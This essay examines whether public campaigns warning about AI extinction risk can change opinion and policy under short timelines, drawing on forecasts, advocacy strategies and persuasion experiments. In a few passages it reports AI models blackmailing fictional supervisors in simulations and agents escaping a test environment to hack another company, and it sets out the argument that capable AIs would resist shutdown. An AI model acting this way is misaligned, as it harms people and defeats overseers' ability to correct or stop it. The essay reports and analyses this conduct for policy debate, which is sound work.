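# Public education campaigns about advanced AI risk: do they work when time is short?

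## What public education about AI risk tries to do, and what short timelines mean

Public education campaigns about advanced AI risk tell the general public that AI systems more capable than today's could do very large harm, up to human extinction, above all if people lose control of them. Nonprofits, AI researchers and video makers run these campaigns. They usually focus on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many campaigners expect it within a few years, which leaves them little time to change public opinion and even less to change the law.

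The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the most outspoken groups on AI risk. The nonprofit has studied the problem for two decades and now wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher said that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely".

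### The message in four steps

Spelled out, the message campaigners want people to understand goes like this:

1. AI companies aim to build systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody can yet reliably make such systems do what their makers intend.
3. Such systems could resist correction or shutdown.
4. The result could be catastrophic.

The fullest public statement of the reasoning is MIRI's *The Problem*. It starts from the companies' stated goal, an AI general enough to do anything a person can do, and adds that progress need not stop at the human level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, went from no knowledge of the game to a level above any human player in three days. Some company leaders now talk the same way. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered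 the post and politicians' replies to it.

Few people doubt that the companies have this aim, but whether they can achieve it is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a transformative tool like electricity and the internet, not a separate species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists the theses it rejects in their article, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

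The claim that nobody can reliably steer such systems rests on how engineers make them. Engineers use a training algorithm to adjust a huge network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. MIRI argues that this selects for outward behaviour and leaves the goals inside unknown. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until people invented junk food. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree here too, and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs.

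MIRI argues that a machine would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and gathers resources. A sufficiently capable planner will therefore treat shutdown as an obstacle. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument as "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and note that it depends on certain assumptions, which philosophers tend to challenge. Campaigners can also point to events. TVW mentions reports that leading models broke out of tests and hacked real companies, and that models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in simulations.

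*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. About 35 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while 51 percent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field found that the people least familiar with such ideas worried least, and suggests that teaching the concepts more clearly would help. That may be right, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI go and read about it. The sample is also limited, because only about one in ten of those contacted replied and the roughly ten safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship programme.

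Views on the size of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by AI Impacts said about 10 percent. (Field's summary of that survey has roughly 40 percent of respondents above 10 percent, so the median can be no higher than that.) Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the takeover risk overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the bigger danger. Other sceptics complain that doomsday talk draws attention away from present harms and invites rules that suit the largest firms. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, criticises the people giving the warnings, arguing that a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the product is, though such a warning could still be true.

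When judging a campaign, it matters whether it teaches that AI could kill us or that it will. It also matters whether viewers understand the four steps, since they can come away with either message without having grasped any of them.

### How campaigners deliver it

The main formats differ mostly in how much of the argument they have room for.

- Open letters put a short claim above many names; CAIS's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from the Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and its purpose was to make the worry easier to voice.
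- Books have space for the whole argument and the replies to objections, for the few who finish them.
- Long videos and podcasts explain the case in anything from ten minutes to several hours.
- Short clips, made for social media feeds, usually carry one claim or one striking moment.
- Paid advertisements buy attention from people who did not ask for it, as with the Do Not Accept campaign that MIRI launched in November 2026, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York.
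- Documentaries tell the story through people and events, at feature length.
- Public talks bring a speaker and an audience together; the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of them in November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.
- Protests show that some people care enough to turn up, and leave most of the explaining to the press coverage.

Many campaigns attach a request to their message. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, combines a warning about extinction with a demand to prohibit superintelligence and a "take action" button.

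### What short timelines are

"AI timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. People with short timelines think that AI able to cause or prevent a catastrophe will probably arrive within a few years. People who seem to disagree about timelines are often talking about different milestones. Zvi lists several, including an AI with a given ability, AI taking over AI research, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. The milestone that matters for a campaign is what he calls the point of no return. After that point, which may come well before any visible disaster, human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

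Forecasters who expected advanced AI soon shortened their timelines considerably in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Within days Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. By this they mean an AI that, working alone, a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that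 AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Zvi, who is not a sceptic of short timelines, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of human-level general AI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

The case for longer timelines starts from how AI performs in ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from inside the companies and found that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks had pointed to tasks more than thirty times as long. Naam gives reasons to distrust early arrival dates but doesn't offer one of his own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks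 more favorable because its bar is lower than 80 percent success. It reports that agents complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The two findings are compatible, but a success rate that doubles in seven months does not clearly support timelines of decades.

Truly late dates appear only in older surveys of AI researchers. Field reports that their medians fell around 2060, but warns that results even a few years old may no longer hold. Cautious forecasters also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

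A campaigner may have one year or ten, and probably cannot tell which. Common Dreams reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Zvi advises planners that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it collapses when 2027 passes quietly.

### From exposure to policy

For a campaign to achieve what its backers want, people have to encounter the message, understand it, believe it, give it priority over other concerns (political scientists call this salience) and act on it. Then a government has to respond. The table follows two imaginary campaigns through these steps. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage is the share of people from the row above who also complete the next step.

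| Step | What has to happen | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person sees or hears the message | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Comprehension | The person can say roughly what the danger is and why | 300,000 (30%) | 120,000 (60%) |
| Belief | The person thinks it is probably true | 120,000 (40%) | 60,000 (50%) |
| Salience | The person ranks it among the most important issues | 6,000 (5%) | 6,000 (10%) |
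| Action | The person writes to a representative | 600 (10%) | 1,200 (20%) |
| Policy | A government changes a rule | unknown | unknown |

Campaign A reached five times as many people and produced half as many letters. Because the shares multiply, a low share at one step can cancel out a high share at another, so the number of people reached is not enough to predict the number of letters. The last row is a count of letters, and its significance depends on where they go. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, A's 600 letters come to one or two per office, but if they go to only ten offices, each gets sixty. Even small numbers may matter. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90 percent of congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, though the surveys record staff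 opinion, not how members voted.

Real campaigns can fail at any of these points. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the forum user rcc complained that MIRI's Do Not Accept advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, so a newcomer might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. This is one reader's untested guess, but it describes exposure without comprehension. 80,000 Hours sees a gap at a later point, arguing that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't care about it enough. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a person who reads an AI researcher's warning of human extinction, perhaps mentions it to someone in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to summarise a document.

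People can also skip steps. Another user replied to rcc that plenty of people already distrust AI companies, and someone like that might sign a petition against superintelligence without following the argument. Their signature counts as much as any other, but it may not mean the same thing to the politician who receives it. 80,000 Hours advises constituents who fear extinction or loss of control to say so directly, so that the office does not group them with everyone else who dislikes AI.

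### Recruitment and elite outreach

Specialist recruitment and elite outreach use some of the same material as public education. Specialist recruitment means finding people who will work on AI safety or policy full time, so it needs deep understanding from very few people. If twenty of campaign A's million viewers took such jobs, that would be an excellent recruiting result but would not change public opinion. Elite outreach means directly persuading legislators, officials, journalists and company leaders. It can leave out mass exposure because the people it persuades can act on the argument themselves.

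Public education, elite outreach and recruitment overlap in practice. A constituent who visits her representative after watching a video was reached by public education and is now doing elite outreach. 80,000 Hours wrote its guide for people who cannot change jobs, but it lists among the benefits of talking to friends that one of them may start working on AI risk full time. Campaigners still have to choose where to put money and staff time, and they disagree about which activity should get them when time is short.

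## The case for and against educating the public when time is short

Supporters of funding public education argue that governments can stop or slow the development of superintelligence, and will if enough voters make it a top concern. They say most people already want AI developed cautiously but rank it below other issues, so a campaign should try to make people care more. 80,000 Hours makes this whole argument in a guide from December 2026. Many opponents agree about the danger but think legislators are a better audience.

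### Whether governments can act, and what moves them

80,000 Hours argues that the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race if it wanted to. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. If China carried on alone, the guide suggests technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage, which could itself start a conflict.

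In practice, a halt would be cruder than this suggests. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a hardware lab that builds prototype tools for checking what AI chips are doing. He told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this problem, and that if the US and China struck a deal next month, their only option would be to shut data centres down entirely. People would then lose the everyday uses of AI along with the dangerous ones, so voters would have to want a halt much more strongly.

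80,000 Hours stresses that governments are moved by politicians' dread of being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about. MIRI's communications strategy (2024) says that elected officials want to please their constituents. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public does not treat an issue as important, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Given the tech lobby and the Trump administration, it says they are likely to favour speed over safety.

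But governments handle some dangers without public pressure. The LessWrong forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement* gives biological weapons and asteroid impacts as examples, and adds that voters seem to have had little influence on the US executive order on AI or the export controls.

The trouble with the comparison is that nobody makes money from asteroids. Quiet administration works best when a measure costs powerful people little. Some AI measures are like that. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists a few that both parties already like, such as making companies guard their models against theft and protecting whistleblowers. A ban on superintelligence is another matter. ControlAI campaigns for one and is open about the price: Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, write that it would mean giving up economic and military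 advantages. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

The 2026 midterm elections give a rough idea of how much public concern a costly measure needs. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash that gave the Democrats a big win. Yet he finds that tough rules still lack the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. This fits the guide's estimate that stopping the race would require AI risk to be the country's top priority, or maybe its second or third.

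Public pressure could do some good even if it falls well short of its goal. A company is more likely to let outside testers examine its models if a refusal would make headlines. A legislator who has just heard a demand for a total ban may find a licensing scheme moderate.

### Telling people and making them care

80,000 Hours and ControlAI both want to reach the public, but 80,000 Hours thinks people don't care enough about the risk, while ControlAI thinks nobody has told them about it. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, says in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most people, including policymakers, have never heard of extinction risk or of what it would take to prevent it. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and Miotti and colleagues report that most of these lawmakers had never had the risk explained to them. *The current bottleneck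 is political will, not research*, by the head of a think tank that does similar work, describes a ladder of understanding for policymakers and estimates that the median meeting with a senior one starts below the bottom rung.

Both diagnoses could be right, since a person can feel uneasy about AI without ever having heard the argument about extinction. But if a campaign has a year, it matters a great deal which obstacle is bigger. One clear explanation might be enough for people who haven't heard the argument, while those who have heard it and still rank AI fifteenth may agree with the explanation without giving AI a higher priority.

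ControlAI thinks awareness is the bottleneck, but its plan also needs people to care about the issue. It assumes that the average person must see each key message at least seven to ten times just to remember it. One hurdle it considers is that the issue must become one of the ten most salient in the US and in two or three other major countries. ControlAI puts the chance of winning an international ban at about 10 percent on a budget of $50 million a year and about 30 percent on $500 million, though it says these odds come mostly from gut feeling.

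A campaign also needs the public to care about the right thing. Miotti and colleagues argue that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and can do harm, because politicians under pressure will reach for half-measures, and only people who understand the extinction risk will refuse them. MIRI similarly fears that ordinary politics will weaken strong laws into "ineffective compromises". This makes educating the public harder, since general unease spreads more easily than a specific argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that talk of extinction has worked on parliamentarians, but argues that it is the wrong frame for building public pressure and that campaigners should begin with what people already care about. That may well be quicker, but people won over by worries about jobs may press for laws about jobs rather than laws to prevent extinction.

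### Getting ready for the next incident

It may take an event rather than a campaign to make people care. 80,000 Hours expects future incidents to raise public worry suddenly. Wiblin thinks that slowing the AI race meaningfully will probably take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face hacks of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company. On this view, educating people beforehand gives them a way to understand the shock when it comes. Wiblin says that what governments do then will depend on "the ideas lying around".

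People can draw different lessons from the same incident. Someone who has never heard the argument about loss of control could blame the Hugging Face hacks on poor computer security and ask for better firewalls, while someone who knows the argument would notice that nobody had told the agents to attack. Officials seem to have the same difficulty. In *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, another version of the same post, the think tank head writes that Anthropic's model Fable 5 brought a brief period of attention while policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks.

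MIRI planned for this in 2024. Its strategy separates "wave" content, which responds to the news and soon disappears, from "rock" content such as books and websites, which stays useful for years. A person who hears about the danger on a talk show might look it up and find a full explanation, but only if someone has already written it.

Britain came close to testing the value of preparation in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that within three days over 70 parliamentarians publicly called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill. ControlAI had been briefing British lawmakers since December 2024 and already had the bill ready. The episode is good evidence that preparation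 helps, but ControlAI had prepared legislators, and nobody has shown that the wider public responds to an incident in the same way.

MIRI's strategy also gives a reason not to count on incidents at all. MIRI says that nobody can really demonstrate the capabilities that worry it most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". There may never be an incident that is serious enough to teach people about the danger but still leaves time to act.

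### Legislators are quicker to reach

*Should AI safety be a mass movement* leans towards lobbying legislators, partly because that seems faster than changing the public's mind. Figures from Britain support this. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on the outreach. Sixteen months later, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, which mentions extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Nearly half of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which on their own won an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had the chance to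 comment on the draft.

Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, who could in principle meet every member within three to six months. The same budget would let ControlAI show its advertisements to a tenth of American adults about thirty times each. So a campaign can reach either audience quickly, though only the legislators can vote on a bill.

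Signatures are easier to get than votes, however. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while the companies mostly meet ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry over the period, against about one for ControlAI. The journalist Ezra Klein told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that experts who want influence in Washington have to move there and spend years building relationships. If he is right, a first briefing can be arranged in weeks, but gaining real influence takes about as long as a public campaign. Elections also remove supporters from office. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of British Conservative MPs, took 15 years to grow to more than 130 members and dropped to 49 after the 2024 election.

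MIRI considers policymakers the main audience but calls targeting them alone "expensive and probably insufficient", partly because some lack the background to check its claims and turn to others for advice. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* covers civil servants, the media and civil society as well as lawmakers. Neither group treats the choice between policymakers and the public as all or nothing, and most of the disagreement is about where to spend additional money.

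Another reason to prefer a small audience is that a public argument may turn into a party argument. The LessWrong post warns that once voters split into camps for and against safety, it becomes harder to work with the party that opposes it. Miotti and colleagues expect extinction to be different, since it would kill people of every party and income. One commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum version of the plan, objected in terms of "mistake vs conflict theory", the distinction between disputes where someone has the facts wrong and those where people want different things. The objection has some merit, since an investor who expects to get rich before anything goes wrong may fully understand the risk. However, the LessWrong post concedes that AI safety had already become political before anyone made much effort to involve the public.

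### Working out the timing with numbers

Short timelines weaken the case for every slow method. Suppose that human decisions can still change the outcome today, and that the chance of this remaining true halves every *h* years. A method that takes *t* years to work then has a 2^(−t/h) chance of working in time. The table illustrates this with two invented halving times, three years for short timelines and fifteen for longer ones, and is not a forecast. The last row gives the average for someone who finds the two equally likely.

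| Chance of still being in time | Pays off after 1 year | Pays off after 3 years | Pays off after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 3 years | 79% | 50% | 10% |
| Halves every 15 years | 95% | 87% | 63% |
| Either, equally likely | 87% | 69% | 36% |

If the chance halves every three years, the ten-year method would have to achieve eight times as much as a one-year method to be worth the same money, while a three-year method would have to achieve only 1.6 times as much. If the chance halves every fifteen years, the ten-year method would need to achieve only about one and a half times as much as the one-year method.

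When comparing the timing of two methods, only the difference between their delays matters. Suppose briefing legislators takes six months, shifting public opinion takes two years, and the government then needs another year to act. Elite outreach could then produce a policy after a year and a half, and public education after three years. If the chance of being in time halves with every three years of delay, it is 71 percent for elite outreach and 50 percent for public education. Public education would still be the better choice if it were more than 1.4 times as likely to produce the policy, assuming both were in time. Someone who thinks legislators won't pass a ban without public pressure could easily believe that. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against trying to change the culture over a decade, but a fairly weak one against a campaign that works within two or three years.

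It is not obvious whether a given campaign will produce results quickly or slowly. An advertisement can reach people within weeks, but Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, includes building a movement and writing a book among the projects that produce results only after a number of years. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that short timelines make outreach the most urgent work in AI safety and that strategies needing many years deserve less weight, yet he proposes a massive global movement, which would be slow to build.

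Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, works through a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project that implies a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. A campaign that took effect by January 2029 would have a 72 percent chance of doing so before transformative AI arrived. The chance falls to 37 percent for January 2033 and 24 percent for January 2037. These figures somewhat overstate campaigners' chances, because the point of no return could come before the AI does and because forecasts have moved earlier since Ord wrote. Ord's own forecast is much wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. On those figures, even a ten-year project would more likely than not finish in time. He advises giving early arrival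 somewhat more weight than the raw probabilities justify, because the world would be least prepared then, but not planning for it alone.

### First impressions and failed predictions

A hurried campaign may also leave people with the wrong idea. Someone who first encounters the subject through a silly clip about killer robots may dismiss everything they hear later as science fiction. According to the LessWrong post, honest argument is much harder in front of a mass audience, where misconceptions spread easily. Campaigners could correct a bad start if they had ten years, but they may not have time if they had only two.

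Being careful also slows publication. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of MIRI's communications staff says the group had published disappointingly little in six months, a sixth of a three-year window, because of its strict standards. The staff member adds that respectability may be overrated "but credibility is not".

Campaigns can easily lose credibility by naming dates. Ord observes that experts who name a year may mean a median estimate, but most people take it as a deadline and complain once it passes. He expects such complaints in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario intended as an illustration but reported by many media outlets as a sharp prediction.

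The timing formula also gives the probability that a warning will be wrong. Even someone with the very pessimistic view that the chance of still having time to act halves every three years should expect a warning of "three years left" to be wrong half the time. With a halving time of fifteen years, it would be wrong 87 percent of the time. The warning would seem wrong even more often, because the point of no return could pass without any visible sign.

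If 2030 comes with clever AI assistants, some lost jobs and a lot of fraud but no catastrophe, politicians who signed warnings will look silly and the subject will be harder to raise, perhaps just as the danger is becoming acute. AI may be so impressive by then that nobody will laugh at people who worried about it, but impressive products that do no obvious harm can also reassure people. Experience since 2023 doesn't settle which is more likely. Campaigners still quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction to legislators, but it gave no date that could pass and discredit it.

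Campaigners can avoid most of this harm by saying they don't know the timing. Ord compares the situation to a volcano with a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. A mayor who heard that figure would have to act, and nobody could fairly call the warning false if the year passed without an eruption. But it is hard to keep a figure like "20 percent" intact in an interview. Coxon said "could", and some people who repeat a line like his will drop the word.

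### Whether attention speeds up the race

A campaign against superintelligence also advertises it, including to investors and generals. Anyone who hears that a machine could overpower governments learns how valuable it would be to own. The danger goes beyond the free advertising that Serazio complains of, because a rival who believes superintelligence is powerful but does not believe it is uncontrollable has a good reason to build it first.

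China is the obvious case. In 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, Gewirtz, a historian and former White House official, says that many Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously and that the government has taken it much less seriously, though this is changing. He expects the clearest sign of a shift to be something material, such as Beijing centralising computing power or buying more of the Nvidia chips it has so far rationed, but either step would look a lot like joining the race.

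But Gewirtz also thinks that China's approach to AI safety would change most in response to its own sense of the risks at home, followed by seeing the US regulate its own companies. An American campaign that led to such regulation would therefore help. He says the AI model Claude Mythos has done most to shape Beijing's thinking over the past year or so, and campaigners had no part in making it. Ten years ago, when few powerful people had thought about superintelligence, publicity might have given them the idea. Now that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on the hardware, the main competitors would probably learn very little from one more warning. Governments that have not yet joined in could learn more, so a campaign aimed at them should take more care to explain why the winner would lose control too.

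### People who reject the message itself

Some sceptics doubt the danger itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, and Yann LeCun argues that centralised control is the bigger threat. If either view is right, a campaign does more damage the better it works, and a fast one is worse than a slow one. To answer these sceptics, campaigners have to win the argument about the risk itself, because changing a campaign's timing or audience doesn't address their objections.

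Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, but he is sceptical of regulating it in advance. He thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", partly because people predict the effects of technology badly. He told 80,000 Hours that when the iPhone came out in 2007, it was easy to foresee a web browser in every pocket but very hard to foresee Uber.

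Waiting is sensible when people can repair the damage afterwards, as they mostly could with Uber. Campaigners claim that nobody could repair extinction, so the disagreement comes back to whether the risk is real. Ball's account of democracy doesn't count against public education. He says that the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to react to it, and campaigners are trying to give people that impulse.

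### Facts that would decide between public and elite outreach

Whether to educate the public depends first on the campaign's goal. Security rules and whistleblower protection already have supporters in both parties, so a few dozen good meetings with policymakers may do more for them than a million views. A ban would set the government against some of the richest companies in the world, and the midterms suggest that passing one would take more public concern than AI has yet attracted.

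It also depends on how soon elite outreach runs out of people to brief. Congress has 535 voting members. If ControlAI got its $50 million and briefed them all in six months, a second round of briefings would presumably achieve less than the first. The next dollar might then achieve more if spent on the public, even if it was right to start with legislators. At current funding levels that point is some way off in the US, where about one staff member had met 18 members of Congress in five months.

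Nobody knows yet whether politicians' signatures lead to votes. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. If the government opposed it and most of ControlAI's signatories in the Commons still voted for it, that would be strong evidence that briefings alone can sway a legislature. If most of them didn't, the case for public pressure would look much stronger.

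Someone needs to measure how long a campaign takes to raise the priority people give AI, and how long the effect lasts. ControlAI already plans to concentrate on selected US states, so it could take a group of similar states and advertise in a randomly chosen half. It could then ask people in all of them to name the most important issues before the campaign, just after it and six months later. If the difference between the two halves had vanished by the last survey, campaigners would do better to save the money for the weeks after the next AI incident.

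## Experiments on whether warnings change people's minds

To test warnings about advanced AI, some researchers asked the same people about AI before and after a warning (a pre-post design). Others ran randomised experiments, comparing people randomly assigned to see a warning with people who weren't. In most of the studies, people worried more straight after the warning, though the largest experiments found only a small increase. None of the researchers checked later whether the worry had lasted.

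### The first before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Each participant read or watched one real media item, such as a 500-word Vox article or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Both before and after doing so, they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

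On average, 40 percent of participants added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up, ranging from 26 to 64 percent across items. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

The list question is close to a memory test, because someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can include AI among three things that could do so just by remembering the video. Even so, about 60 percent of participants did not move AI up. The scoring was also lopsided, because it counted everyone who moved AI up but did not subtract those who moved it down.

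The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 0.7 points among people who watched a Fox News video and by 1.5 among those who saw items from CNN or The Economist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, raised the average estimate of extinction risk the most, by 11 percentage points.

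The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with just under 60 percent for Fox News. But only 50 people saw each item, so the margins of error are wide. For example, 48 percent moved AI up their list after seeing the CNN item, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The items also differed in speaker, length and argument, and any of these could explain why some persuaded more people than others. Finding out which warning works best requires a test designed to compare them, such as the Seismic Foundation's message test.

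Before seeing any media items, 6.9 percent of participants in the first round listed AI as a possible cause of extinction. Four months later, after ChatGPT had become famous, 12.3 percent did. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.) The two samples were not identical, but the news may have raised awareness of the risk more in those four months than most campaigns could.

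### Why a gain from before to after can mislead

Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent before watching a video and 20 percent after it. Some of that ten-point rise may have causes other than the video, and the rest may not mean much outside the survey.

1. He answered the same question twice. He may have picked his first number without much thought, and he would have had longer to think by the second even if the video had been about gardening. A comparison group that watched a gardening video would show how much this matters, and the Observatory didn't have one.
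2. He could guess what the researchers wanted. A question about extinction, a video about extinction and then the same question again make the purpose fairly obvious, and some people will oblige.
3. The researchers paid him to watch. If only one person in ten would have watched the video on their own phone, a gain of ten points among viewers is an average gain of one point among all the people who came across it.
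4. He answered within minutes, while the video was still fresh. He might give a different number next week.

Random assignment solves the first problem. Both groups answer the questions but only one sees the warning, so the difference between their answers is the effect of the warning plus any shift people make to please the researchers. Most experiments still have the other problems, because participants are paid to read the warning and the experiment ends ten minutes later.

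### What random assignment shows

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the sceptics' complaint about distraction in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants came from Prolific, and most were American. They were randomly assigned to see either nothing or five headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi published their predictions before collecting the data, which stopped them from picking the best-looking result afterwards.

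The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a single step and the rest had not moved. On a ten-point version of the same question, the increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The effect is probably real but small, perhaps because people saw only five headlines with no argument behind them.

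The extinction headlines did not consistently distract people from present harms. In the first experiment, they made people slightly more worried about present harms. In the second, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The drop disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants. Participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction whichever headlines they saw.

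*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at policy and public debate and finds little support for the distraction claim there either, since attention to present harms has held up and sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, but nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction debate.

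Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a much stronger warning, though they mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording. A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of three alarming pieces: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

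The human-like wording made almost no difference, so campaigners probably don't need to worry about writing that an AI "wants" something. The content made more difference. The table gives the average change in each group's answers on five-point scales.

| What people read | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Confidence in safety testing | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
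| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday packet | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

For the Doomsday group, Hou and colleagues only compared readers' answers before and after reading. They found very strong evidence that these readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, strong evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing, and no clear change in their fear of losing control.

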